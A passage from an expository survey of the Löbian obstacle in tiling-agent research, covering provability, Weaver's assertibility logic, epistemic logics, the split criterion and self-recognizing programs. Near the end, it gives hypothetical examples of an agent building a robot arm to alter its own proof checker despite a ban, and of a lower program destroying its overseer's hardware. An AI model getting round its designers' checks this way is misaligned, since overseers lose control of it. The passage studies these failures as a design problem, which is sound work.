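The first row matters for agents whose goal is that something never happens, since they need a successor's theory only to be consistent. For these agents, one can replace the soundness schema in each theory of the guarded sequence with the statement "the next theory is consistent." If ZF is consistent, all these statements are true, so every theory in the sequence is sound. Fallenstein's descending sequence of sound theories, each proving the next consistent, has the same property. In principle, a controller keeping a boiler's pressure below its limit could therefore start an endless line of successors that all use sound theories. But none of them could prove that the whole line continues this way, because that would bring back the collapse.

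The list in the second row could serve agents that have to open a valve sooner or later. But each theory that Pakhomov and Walsh use for it includes the false claim that a certain weak part of PA proves a false Σ1 sentence. This claim is too complicated for 1-consistency to exclude. If the first agent's theory is sound, no endless list of this kind exists for goals from the third rung of the ladder, such as "from some time on, the pressure stays below the limit".

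Łełyk and Walsh construct endless lists for every level of n-consistency by allowing uncomputable definitions, and they show that whether such a list exists depends on how one encodes it in arithmetic. This is of little use to agents that are programs. If they live in a computable world, anyone could compute the list of their theories by simulating them.

Pakhomov and Walsh use a stronger notion of soundness for theories whose language also covers sets of numbers. Such a theory is sound in their sense if its theorems of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." are true. No infinite sequence of these sound theories, computable or not, has each theory proving the next one sound. Each theory therefore has an ordinal rank, which measures how far such a sequence can descend from it. If one starts with ACA₀, a standard theory of this kind, and adds a soundness statement α times, the resulting theory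 has rank exactly α. So an agent at level α can't get a longer line of successors by giving them theories from outside the stack.

Fallenstein's second way round the finite limit uses a single theory for all generations and adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every sentence C that the theory proves, an extra axiom states that if κ is above 0, then C holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. An agent in Quirrell's game accepts a program if the theory proves the program safe for κ steps. The agent can accept itself because any program it accepts is provably safe for κ steps and therefore, by the axiom, safe for κ − 1 steps, and the agent's own step brings the total to κ. The follow-up post *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* argues that the axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. With κ = 0 the extra axioms have no content, and if they are true for κ = n, everything the theory proves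 is true for n, which is what the axioms state for κ = n + 1. From outside the theory, we can conclude that any finite number of rewrites is safe, but the agent itself can prove safety only for κ steps. This approach allows an endless chain of rewrites but uses weaker mathematics. The theory proves no sentence of ordinary arithmetic that PA does not prove, because putting 0 for κ throughout a proof makes every extra axiom trivial. Fallenstein's first proof was faulty, and its replacement had a gap at the step from single sentences to sentences with a variable, which he later reported having closed.

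## An agent's trust in its own future reasoning

An agent can run into the Löbian obstacle without building a successor. Suppose a program that reasons in T proves a sentence A on Friday, deletes the proof to save space and keeps a note that A has a proof. On Saturday, after a restart, it reads the note. A reader of Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) described a case like this and asked whether Friday's result still counts as the program's own reasoning. The program still has the same code and axioms, and it may be able to establish that the note is genuine, which would give it □A. But because of Löb's theorem, it has no general way to infer A from □A, so it has to find the proof again.

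Weaver describes four cases of this kind. In each, the machine M reasons in T, is allowed to take a certain action once it has established A, and gets within one step of establishing A.

| Situation | What M can prove | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that uses T reports a proof of A. | □A | from □A to A |
| M can show that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long to write out. | □A | from □A to A |
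| A is a general claim, "for every n, A(n)", and M can show that T proves every instance. | for every n, □A(n) | from there to "for every n, A(n)" |
| M can show that A is either true or provable. | A or □A | from there to A |

Only the first case involves a second machine, and there M can get by with checking the assistant's proof.

### A proof too long to write out

Suppose the owner of a boiler has a controller that acts on proofs in T. M may switch it on after establishing the following sentence, which we call C:

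No proof in T of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols ends in 0 = 1.

M could settle C by checking every string of that length, a finite search that no computer will ever complete. But a short argument in T shows that C is provable. Either the search would find nothing, in which case a full record of it amounts to a proof of C, or it would find a proof of 0 = 1, in which case T proves every sentence, including C. M thus has a short proof of □C. M also has a program that would print a proof of C, given enough time.

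M is still not allowed to switch on the controller, because it cannot derive C from □C in T. Weaver writes that "M cannot even trust itself," since M would be relying only on what it would itself prove, given enough time.

### Every instance, but not the general claim

T can prove every instance of a claim without proving the general claim, as PA does with Goodstein's theorem. Weaver's example is the statement that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 nines. This might hold for every n without any common reason, and nobody would expect M to notice that it does. The puzzling case is when T proves a single sentence stating that every instance is provable, but still doesn't prove the general claim.

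The argument about C provides an example, since it does not depend on the number 10¹⁰⁰. Let A(n) be "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1". For any n, either a finite search confirms A(n), or T is inconsistent and proves A(n) anyway. T can carry out this reasoning for all n at once, so:

T ⊢ for every n, □A(n).

If T could infer "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent. This is essentially Weaver's proof, which he traces to the logician Solomon Feferman. It applies to every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list, so no such theory always infers the general claim from "every instance is provable".

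Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had hoped for a theory that can pass from "for every x, φ(x) is provable" to "for every x, φ(x)", and their 2013 draft states that each theory in its guarded sequence can do this. If set theory is consistent, the statement is wrong about each theory's own proofs, because every theory in the sequence meets the conditions of Weaver's proof. The statement is correct only if "provable" means provable in the next theory in the sequence. Vₙ can pass from "for every x, Vₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)" to "for every x, φ(x)" because it contains the soundness schema for Vₙ₊₁ for formulas with a free variable.

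The consistency of T also illustrates the fourth case, which Weaver owes to a suggestion by Cameron Freer. T proves this sentence:

T is consistent, or T proves that T is consistent.

If the first half fails, T proves everything, so the second half holds. An outsider would argue that T is consistent either way, since what T proves is true. M cannot assume that what T proves is true, because that is the soundness schema again.

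### Acting on "A is provable"

Under the relaxed rule from earlier, M may act on a proof of □A whenever it could act on a proof of A. One can extend the rule to □□A and so on, to any fixed depth. M can then act on the assistant's report, on Friday's note and on the short proof of □C. It can also combine a reported result with its own reasoning. Fallenstein imagines a theorem prover whose display shows a lemma A, and an AI that has proved "if A, then action X is safe". The AI can show that both A and this implication are provable. It follows that "X is safe" is provable, which is enough for the AI to take action X under the relaxed rule.

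The new rule never permits an action that the old one would have ruled out forever, provided that T is 1-consistent. If such a T proves □A, a proof of A really exists, and M would have reached it eventually. The rule only saves time. (With the theory U from earlier, which proves its own inconsistency, the rule would be a disaster. U proves that every sentence is provable in U, so M could do anything.)

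The first two cases only require saving time. In the other two, T may have no proof of A for M to reach, however long it waits. If A is the consistency of T, then a sound T proves neither A nor □A. T can carry out the proof of Gödel's second theorem, so it proves that □A implies □(0 = 1). If T proved □A, it would therefore also prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory does not do. The same reasoning applies to □□A and every greater depth.

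The fourth case would reduce to the second if T proved A → □A, since "A or □A" would then give □A. T proves A → □A when A is a Σ1 sentence such as "the valve opens at some time", but generally not when A is a sentence such as "the pressure never exceeds the limit". Whether M gets stuck on "A or □A" can therefore depend on the kind of goal its owner chose.

Weaver rejects two bolder repairs. The first lets M delete "it is provable that" wherever it occurs. But PA proves, by Gödel's second theorem, that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting "PA proves" turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent. The second adds a truth predicate to T, so that M can argue that A is true in either case. If the predicate covers every sentence of its own language, Curry's paradox returns. If it covers only the original language,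 it does not apply to proofs that use the new predicate, and M may well be relying on such proofs.

### Provable at some depth

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) records that Weaver presented his paper on the first day of a workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same doubt about the repeated-provability rule. Suppose the theorem prover follows that rule itself and displays A once it has proved A, or □A, or □□A, and so on. When M sees A on the display, it can conclude that A is provable at *some* depth. M's own rule covers each particular depth, but M does not know which one applies. If the display also showed the depth, M could add 1 to it and act. Without that number, M cannot use the prover's result, even though the prover accepts results on exactly the same grounds as M.

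One could widen the rule again. Let D(A) be the sentence "for some n, A is provable at depth n", and let M act on a proof of "A or D(A)". Now suppose the prover adopts this rule as well. When A appears, M can conclude

□(A or D(A)),

whereas its rule asks for "A or D(A)" without the box. D(A) states that a certain number exists, and T cannot rule out that it proves such a statement when there is no such number, as U does about the search for a contradiction. Löb's theorem shows that no cleverer argument will help. If T could remove the box for every A, it would prove "A or D(A)" for every A, including 0 = 1. It would then prove that 0 = 1 is provable at some depth, which is false if T is sound. One could also add the boxed sentence to the list of things M may act on, but once the prover makes the same addition, M is one box short again.

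Fallenstein came to think that M may be right to refuse, and explained why with a parable. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She heard it from her thesis advisor, who uses exactly the same system of reasoning and accepts nothing without proof. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on forever, because history in this world has no beginning. Everyone in the chain has carefully checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

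Any solution has to exclude such a chain, so some quantity must decrease as one traces a claim back from prover to prover, and it must eventually reach zero. This quantity is the strength of the theory in the stack of theories, and the depth in the case of repeated provability. A prover that learns A from a display showing 1584 must itself show at least 1585, so tracing the claim back always leads to a prover that actually proved A. Fallenstein found the idea attractive because every prover in the sequence can use PA and none loses any mathematical strength.

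Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the parable needs an infinite past and that infinite worlds cause other problems, and replied that ordinary mathematics can describe such a world. If a theory allowed the advisors' reasoning, one could turn the story into a proof of a contradiction in that theory. For a theory that contains its own soundness schema, the story is an informal version of the proof that the theory is inconsistent.

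A commenter proposed giving each later advisor an axiom that its predecessor is right, which produces the same stack of theories. This lets advisors trust results from their predecessors but, as the commenter recognized, it does not work for an agent that must trust an unlimited number of later generations.

### A predicate for what one may assert

Weaver's own repair adds the notion of assertibility to T. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, that means an informal proof, an argument that establishes the sentence whether or not it fits into a given formal system. We write Assert(A) for "A is assertible". The predicate may apply to sentences that contain it.

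Four of the principles governing it do most of the work:

- A → Assert(A). Weaver calls this capture.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- The axioms of the system are assertible.

Provability lacked the first of these steps in the fourth case and the second in the third case. Weaver defends capture on the constructive grounds that a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can also show that A has one.

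Let W be T with the new predicate and its axioms. W proves that every theorem of W is assertible. The axioms are assertible by the last principle (which is also an axiom, and is assertible by capture), and the third principle extends assertibility from each line of a proof to the next. W also proves that the consistency of W is assertible. For every n, W proves that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in W" is provable, hence assertible, and the second principle combines these into one general sentence.

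W does not prove its own consistency because it lacks the step from Assert(A) to A, which Weaver calls release. Adding release as an axiom would make W inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible by capture, but it is also not assertible by the equivalence, so W refutes L. With release, Assert(L) would imply L, so refuting L would also refute Assert(L). L would then be not assertible, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. Without release, W proves only that it is false that L is not assertible. In classical logic it would follow that L is assertible, and W could then derive that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic for sentences about assertibility, because in that logic "not not A" does not in general imply A.

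Apart from the paradox, release is hard to justify as an axiom because the justification is circular. Proofs can use the axiom, and the axiom in turn implies that the conclusions of those proofs are true. This problem arises even though it seems obvious that a correct proof never establishes a falsehood. The 2010 paper *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* already identified the circularity, and Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, compares it to a set of axioms that affirms its own consistency. The 2025 system keeps release as a rule of inference, so one may conclude A after proving Assert(A) outright, but may not derive A from merely supposing Assert(A).

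To make this useful to M, Weaver also changes M's rule for acting so that whenever A entitles M to act, Assert(A) does too. If M knows that A is provable, it knows that A is assertible, which is enough for the first two cases. In the third, M infers from "every A(n) is provable" that every A(n) is assertible, and then that the general claim is assertible. In the fourth, each half of "A or □A" implies Assert(A).

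Unlike the rule with repeated provability, this one lets M do something new, which is to act on the consistency of W, even though W will never prove it. Weaver shows that if T is sound, W proves no false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible, assertibly assertible, and so on to any depth. His proof marks sentences as false in stages. The first stage marks the false sentences of arithmetic but no claims of assertibility. Each later stage marks Assert(A) if A was marked at the stage before. No axiom is ever marked, and the rule of inference never leads from unmarked sentences to a marked one.

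This guarantee comes from outside W and requires T to be sound, not just consistent. If T is U, for example, W proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Even for a sound T, W cannot prove that 0 = 1 is *not* assertible, since W could then prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1. All of W's axioms would hold if every sentence were assertible. The 2025 system even proves that 0 = 1 is "not not assertible", which Weaver interprets as being unable to rule out that it is assertible. An agent of this type acts on Assert(A) because its designers have written that rule into it, and they need some other basis for their confidence in the rule.

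The repair also does not extend to a successor that acts. Suppose a parent and its successor both use W, and the successor does b only after proving b → Assert(G), where G is the goal. The parent can show that this implication is assertible. If the successor does b, then "the successor does b" is also assertible, by capture. Together these give Assert(Assert(G)), but the parent follows the same criterion and needs Assert(G).

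Weaver avoids this by letting the number of layers fall with each generation. The first agent may act if it can prove the goal assertible κ₁ times over, its successor needs κ₂ layers, the next needs κ₃, and the axioms state that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. Every agent uses the same theory and can license an action by its successor if it can prove that the successor will take it. No whole numbers satisfy all these equations, since they cannot keep falling forever. But the system is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and large enough numbers satisfy those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and concedes that the construction is nonstandard. He doubts that the problem of delegated action, as posed, has a standard solution.

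### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have their own logics for describing what an agent knows or believes, in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". These logics mostly assume the self-trust that T cannot have. The logician Raymond Smullyan pointed out in 1986 that believing a sentence and proving it in a formal system obey parallel laws. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses this parallel to test the standard logics.

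The best known of them, S5, says of knowledge that:

- what the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ);
- if the agent knows an implication and its "if" part, it knows the conclusion;
- the agent knows every theorem of the logic;
- if the agent does not know something, it knows that it doesn't.

These principles imply that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ, which is called positive introspection. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka rejected the last principle in the list and adopted positive introspection as an axiom, which gives the logic S4.

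Both logics are consistent as they stand, because their language has no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach adds some, such as "if I know this sentence, then φ". K then meets all the conditions for Löb's proof, with positive introspection serving as internal necessitation. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom for every φ, the agent knows every φ, including 0 = 1.

The usual logic of belief, KD45, allows for false beliefs and requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction. Even this requirement cannot be met. The agent believes every theorem, including the one that it does not believe 0 = 1. It therefore believes 0 = 1, by the same argument that led from Löb's theorem to Gödel's second theorem. A fourth logic, which Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann devised in 1988 to combine knowledge and belief, fails in both ways. In that logic the agent also believes that whatever it believes is true. *The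 Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) calls such a belief "already deadly" for predicates of this kind, even without the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true.

Defenders can reply that they never meant these logics to include self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about such sentences and that the field already uses them to define common knowledge: φ is common knowledge if φ holds and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the sentence there refers to itself only as something people know, and never in the "if" part of a conditional. Definitions of this form have a solution in every model of the usual logics and cause no contradiction.

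Ahrenbach drops positive introspection rather than Kφ → φ, because the idea that knowledge must be true would be hard to give up. Keeping introspection and dropping Kφ → φ would give what Smullyan called a modest reasoner, one that trusts the particular conclusions it has reasons for but has no general confidence in its own beliefs. A proof-based agent that uses T is modest in this sense. In the first of Ahrenbach's two replacement logics, an agent may believe φ only if its beliefs leave open that it *knows* φ. In the second, which is weaker, only its knowledge has to leave this open. Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic.

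However, both logics still contain Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and Richard Montague showed in 1963 that these two alone are inconsistent with self-reference. Gorbow (2023) restates the result in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*. Take a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ". If the agent knew δ, then δ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know δ, which is what δ states, so δ is a theorem. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows δ, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use introspection. Ahrenbach's replacements avoid Löb's theorem, but they are still inconsistent with the self-referential sentences they were designed to accommodate.

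One remedy is to let the agent's knowledge be true without letting the agent know that it is. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that a weakening along these lines removes a close relative of the paradox. This doesn't help a proof-based agent, which can act only on what it can prove. The soundness schema for T is already true, but the agent can't use it because it can't prove it.

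Gorbow keeps both the principle that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. He states the principle using a separate truth predicate, replacing Kφ → φ with the axiom that every known sentence is *true*. His system allows inferring φ from "φ is true", or the reverse, only when the premise has been proved outright. Weaver's 2025 system treats release the same way. Gorbow proves his system consistent, but he builds it on a theory of truth with an odd defect. For some property A, that theory proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and every further instance, but also proves that some instance fails.

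## Three design requirements that together create the obstacle

A designer can avoid the Löbian obstacle by requiring less of the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the obstacle to three requirements that their 2013 draft imposes at once, each of which explains one feature of the failed licensing argument. The Vingean principle means that A1 needs the soundness schema for every action A0 might take, not just a proof about one of them. The tiling principle requires both agents to use the same theory T. The naturalistic principle means that A1 has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G", because it judges building A0 by the same rule as writing to a register and so has to show that building A0 serves the goal.

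If a designer drops any one of the three, fairly simple designs get past Löb's theorem.

### Predicting the successor

The Vingean principle takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who thought that an author could not write a convincing character much more intelligent than the author. In the formal version, A1's proof may contain a sentence like

for every action b available to A0, if A0 does b, then T proves b → G,

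but not "A0 will write 2 and 6".

Suppose A1 ignores the principle and runs A0's search itself. It finds that the first proof A0 will reach has code number n and ends in "if A0 writes 2 and 6, then G". For any particular number n and sentence φ, T proves Proof(n, φ) → φ, so A1 obtains the conclusion without the soundness schema. A1 also knows that A0 stops after writing, so it can license A0 even though both use T.

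An A0 of this kind only carries out what A1 has already worked out. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its move in a given position. If they could have done so reliably, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew that it searched for moves leading to winning positions, which was reason enough to build it. The Vingean principle requires a parent to rely on knowledge of this general kind.

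### Settling for a weaker successor

Under the tiling principle, a parent should be able to approve a successor with the same theory and criterion of action. Without this requirement, a parent can reason in ZFC and build a successor that reasons in PA.

A toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) gives an idea of which successors remain. Someone either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether X accepts Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept does too, and so on. To keep time limits out of the model, X may consult an oracle that knows which sentences PA proves. Three winners are easy to write. All of them say yes to chocolate, and they differ in which successors they accept:

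- none;
- only programs with exactly the same source code as X;
- only programs that PA proves to be winners.

The third program is the most flexible of the three and the best judge of other programs. It accepts the first two, which are rigid, and can hand over to them, because PA can prove from their code that they never accept a loser. But it rejects itself, because accepting itself would require PA to prove that PA's own proofs about winners are correct.

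This is why tiling is desirable. An agent that cannot approve its own design can only change into an agent with a different design, and even a small improvement, such as a faster search routine, would require it to give up part of its mathematics. The concern extends beyond proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say in *Understanding Trust* that a property "tiles" if agents maintain it over time. If a safety rule does not tile, it protects people only until the agent next rewrites itself.

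### One rule for every action

Under the naturalistic principle, an agent judges building or changing an agent as it would judge any other action. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes a setting that leaves no room for a special rule. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows for the direct influences between them. The agent is one of the nodes, a function from what it observes to what it does. Its action influences other nodes, and if one of these is also a function from observations to actions, the agent can build a successor by setting that node. Whatever the action, the agent has to prove the same inequality:

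expected utility of this action, given the observation ≥ expected utility of the fallback, given the observation.

One of Soares's examples is Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can build other robots. Its graph has a separate node for each robot at each time step. A robot's action can set its own program at the next step or the program of a robot it has just built. These programs are separate nodes, and the graph doesn't mark either as the robot's "self".

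The proof that a parent may install a similar successor has much the same premises as the one in Fallenstein and Soares. The premises about the world can be lenient, and Soares allows for the installation to fail, for instance because of a cosmic ray, as long as the attempt is still worth making. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth $0, the successor's fallback is worth $1, and the installation has a 1% chance of failing, which costs $50. The attempt is then worth at least 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = $0.49, so the parent may go ahead. But the parent must also prove the soundness schema for the successor's theory, which it can't do if that theory is its own.

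### The split criterion

Under a single rule, then, the parent has to derive that the successor's actions will be good. The 2013 draft shows that this burden disappears if changes to the agent have a rule of their own. The designers label each action as an outside action, such as writing to the registers, or an inside action, such as rewriting the agent's code. An action x meets the split criterion, written ψ(x), if:

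- for an outside action, x → G;
- for an inside action, x → (for every action y available afterwards, y → □ψ(y)).

An action with both labels must pass both tests. The definition of ψ mentions ψ itself, but only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a ψ exists.

Suppose the agent is considering a faster search routine that leaves its theory and its criterion unchanged. It has to prove that its new version will do y only if T proves ψ(y). It can prove this by inspecting the new code, which acts only after the checker has accepted a proof of ψ(y). This was step 1 of the original licensing argument. Step 2, which needed the soundness schema, is no longer necessary, because the inside rule doesn't require the agent to infer ψ(y) from the fact that T proves ψ(y). The agent proves only that the new version will have a proof for whatever number it writes, not that the number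 will be good.

Anyone who believes that T is sound can complete the argument. If the new version takes an outside action y, T proves y → G, and because T is sound, y leads to G. If the new version rewrites itself, T proves that the next version will also act only on proofs, so the same reasoning applies to that version. Every version uses T, so no version has to rely on a weaker theory than the one before it.

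In 2025, *Working through a small tiling result* applied the same idea to the chocolate game. A program counts as good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good. If a program says yes to chocolate and accepts exactly the successors that T proves good, it accepts itself, because the condition it has to check, "if T proves Y good, then T proves Y good", is trivial.

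A commenter worried that a self-referential definition like this might have many solutions, so two teams could build programs that each trusted their own copies but not the other team's. The commenter soon withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem shows that all the solutions are equivalent. Suppose T proves that two versions of "good" agree. Each version mentions itself only inside a box, so it follows that they do agree. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they agree.

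The approach is still brittle. A program that accepts a successor if T proves that T proves it good will accept only good successors when T is sound. Yet the program from the 2025 post refuses to approve this program, because it would have to get from □□ to □, the same difficulty as in Friday's note.

The split criterion can also approve a program that achieves nothing. Suppose a program only installs a fresh copy of itself, repeatedly, and never looks for a proof. Let S be the sentence "every one of these installations meets the criterion". An installation meets the criterion if T proves that the next one does, so T proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem T proves S. The criterion therefore allows the agent to turn itself into this program. The registers then stay at 0 forever, which is harmless but no use to the owner.

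### Why the criterion needs its labels

A criterion without labels would satisfy the naturalistic principle, so one might try to keep the self-reference and drop the split. The simplest attempt is the rule considered earlier, under which an action is acceptable, written χ(x), if it leads to the goal or T proves it acceptable:

χ(x) ↔ (x → G) or □χ(x).

A parent who knows that T proves χ(b) can conclude χ(b) directly from the definition, but by Löb's theorem the same step makes every action acceptable. This is surprising at first. Writing 3 and 5 gives the wrong product, so it seems that T could prove this action acceptable only on the ground that T proves it acceptable, and so on without end, so that no proof could start.

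But a proof in T does not have to follow this chain. Substituting "writing 3 and 5 is acceptable" for φ in the proof of Löb's theorem gives a complete derivation, none of whose lines shows that writing 3 and 5 leads to G.

T itself remains sound, unlike a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, which is inconsistent. "Writing 3 and 5 is acceptable" is a true sentence, because T proves it and so the second half of the definition holds. But the criterion no longer has anything to do with the registers. The outside label in the split criterion prevents this. For writing 3 and 5, ψ(x) is just x → G, which has no box, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

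One reader of the 2013 draft suggested a subtler version. It keeps the inside rule but lets any action qualify under either test:

x → (G, or for every action y available afterwards, y → □ψ(y)).

This version does not follow from its own provability, so the short argument above doesn't apply, but it still fails in the register world. Suppose A0 writes 3 and 5 and then stops. No actions are available afterwards, so the clause beginning "for every action y" is vacuously true, and the write satisfies the criterion.

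### Where the agent ends and the world begins

The labels work only if the designers can say which things belong to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two reasons to doubt this, and the first concerns new hardware. Suppose the agent wants to buy a faster processor. The processor isn't part of the agent yet, so ordering it is an outside action, and the agent has to prove that the order leads to G. But the agent wants the processor to find new proofs, and it would need the soundness schema to show that acting on them will lead to G. Once the processor is installed, loading the search routine onto it is an inside action, which the agent can easily justify even though it couldn't justify the purchase. Moving the line between inside and outside does not help much, because the designers would have to decide in advance where each future piece of equipment belongs.

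The second reason is that an outside device can rewrite the agent. Suppose the designers ban inside actions that alter the proof checker. The agent could build a robot arm that opens its case and alters the checker. The ban would not cover the arm's movements, because they are all outside actions. The agent would still have to prove that the arm's work leads to G, but designers who add such a ban presumably want the checker left alone whatever the agent can prove.

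### Programs that recognize themselves

Programs that approve copies by examining source code have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Wei Dai wrote one for Professor Quirrell's game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. His program contains a description of its own code and doubles down on a new program p if it can prove two things:

1. p never self-destructs.
2. For every program q, if p doubles down on q, then so would Wei Dai's program.

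When p is an exact copy, the second condition is a tautology. It is also provable for many faster or shorter versions. If the theory is sound, no later program self-destructs, because each one accepts only programs that the first would have accepted. According to a comment in the discussion, the program needs only relative consistency instead of consistency.

It is less clear which successors the program would accept besides copies of itself. One commenter initially thought it would also accept versions of itself that used a weaker theory. Another doubted this, because each version's test contains a description of that version, so two versions would be looking for proofs of different formulas. The first commenter conceded the mistake. Fallenstein saw it as a limitation that a successor could do nothing its parent wouldn't do. He added that this might matter less for a design that approaches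 ideal behaviour as one of its settings increases, since a program might then still approve better and better successors.

The time-limited variant of the game uses encryption to answer Yudkowsky's objection that such a parent knows in advance what its child will do. In round n, the program in control receives the next program encrypted with a key that depends on a function f(n), which takes longer to compute in later rounds. The program's time limit is a constant plus a multiple of the time it takes to compute f(n). An early program has no time to decrypt what most of its successors will receive, but it can decrypt the next program and prove it equivalent to itself.

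Wei Dai's second condition satisfies the Vingean principle as Yudkowsky formulated it the following year, since p's choices appear only after "for every program q". The program accepts itself, so it also satisfies the tiling principle. It violates the naturalistic principle because, as Yudkowsky also objected, a copy made out of transistors would not get the special treatment.

The designers could try to extend the treatment to the transistors. If T includes enough physics, the agent may be able to prove that a certain circuit computes the same function as its own code. But the test would then have to approve any action that produces an equivalent agent, including some that also flood the basement. To exclude those, the agent has to consider the action's consequences for the goal. These include whatever the new agent does, so the original agent again needs to trust the new agent's proofs.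 Yudkowsky complained that with these programs "you can't just frame desirable actions in terms of their predicted consequences." He still thought they were worth exploring, and possibly closer to a solution than approaches in which a program has no description of its own code.

A more elaborate program seems to respect all three principles. Wei Dai had suggested an agent that chooses a response to every possible input, assuming that all its copies will follow the same policy. This assumption spares the agent from having to prove from scratch that a copy will behave well. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, which grew out of a conversation with Wei Dai, turns this idea into a precise example.

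In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent must say what a given program returns and name the agent that will succeed it in the next round. The program takes too long to run in the time allowed, but a PA proof of its result is short enough to find. The questions get harder each round, so the first agent doesn't have time to answer them all in advance. The reward is the number of correct answers.

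The agent A uses PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. It first ignores the question and looks for a program B such that the total reward is provably high if every copy of A hands its decisions to B. It finds this one:

Search for a PA proof of what the given program returns, give that answer, and name A as the successor.

A can prove that B's answers are correct. If PA proved a wrong result, it would also prove the right one by calculation, and so would be inconsistent. A then lets B answer the question and name the successor. The successor is A again, with the same theory, so trust does not shrink from one round to the next.

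This works because A uses its extra axiom only to choose B. The choice does not depend on the question, so every copy makes it in the same way, and each copy can predict it without trusting the stronger theory. Although the agent cannot predict the answers, this choice is the only decision for which the Löbian obstacle would matter. The post says that this does not seem to break the Vingean principle as stated. It doubts that tiling researchers would accept the approach, but does not identify a new principle that would exclude it. It tentatively suggests a ban on "meta-quining", though people who first settle on a general way of making decisions and then follow it may be doing something similar.

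A commenter suggested that an agent could use the trick to rely on its own past results. It would replay the few steps in which it used the stronger theory, and accept whatever it proved in PA without redoing the proof. But the commenter thought the trick had a serious limitation. A self-improving successor would need the stronger theory to choose the next successor, and if it is cleverer than its parent, the parent can't replay that choice beforehand. The post's author concluded that the next version of the problem should require real self-improvement. A can approve removing an inefficiency from its own code, but it might as well delete the search for B and appoint a B that just copies itself.

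### A fixed upper level

Designers could also keep one part of the agent permanent instead of making it fully self-modifying. A commenter in *AI reflection problem* proposed a machine made of two programs. The lower program, O, acts in the world, though at first it does nothing. The upper program, M, never changes. It holds the utility function and a probability distribution over possible worlds, and it works through the proofs of a formal theory. If M proves that another program has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program. If M proves that the current O is the best possible, it stops.

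The commenter thought this would keep most of the benefits of self-modification. A machine that could rewrite all its code might take a century to find its first rewrite, and M could use that time to make O self-modifying. The commenter also expected M to find many easy speedups for O without being blocked by Löb's theorem.

That is plausible as long as O is an ordinary controller, whose behaviour M can analyse directly. But if O searches for proofs in M's own theory and acts on them, M has to show that acting on these proofs has high expected utility, which is step 2 of the licensing argument again. A self-modifying O that relies on M's theory raises the same problem.

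The design has one advantage, which is that the levels don't run out as they do in a chain of successors. Suppose M uses T+1, the theory T with its soundness schema, and every O uses T. M can approve any number of O's by the same general argument, because it approves each one itself and no O has to approve the next. The drawback is that M's speed and mathematics stay as its designers made them. If M has to move to a new computer, something has to approve the new M, which uses M's own theory.

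M is also part of the world in which O acts. The commenter admitted that the design treats its programs as if they existed outside the universe, so O might destroy M's hardware, or its own, "with its mining claws". Another participant asked whether any solution would force M to reason about itself and how O's actions affect it. The commenter agreed, and called this the most important family of questions that nobody knew how to answer.

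One could instead make M so simple that O has no way to harm it. A commenter on Fallenstein's game imagined a programming language called Truly Safe, which has no self-destruct instruction. Programs in it accept only successors written in the same language. The interpreter never changes, but everything running inside it can, including programs in other languages from Pascal to Haskell. Fallenstein replied that Quirrell would probably not begin with such a program, and that the challenge was to judge the more interesting ones he might present. Outside the game, a disaster seldom corresponds to a single instruction that the language could leave out. A boiler can burst after a series of ordinary valve movements, and a language that couldn't move valves would be useless for controlling it.

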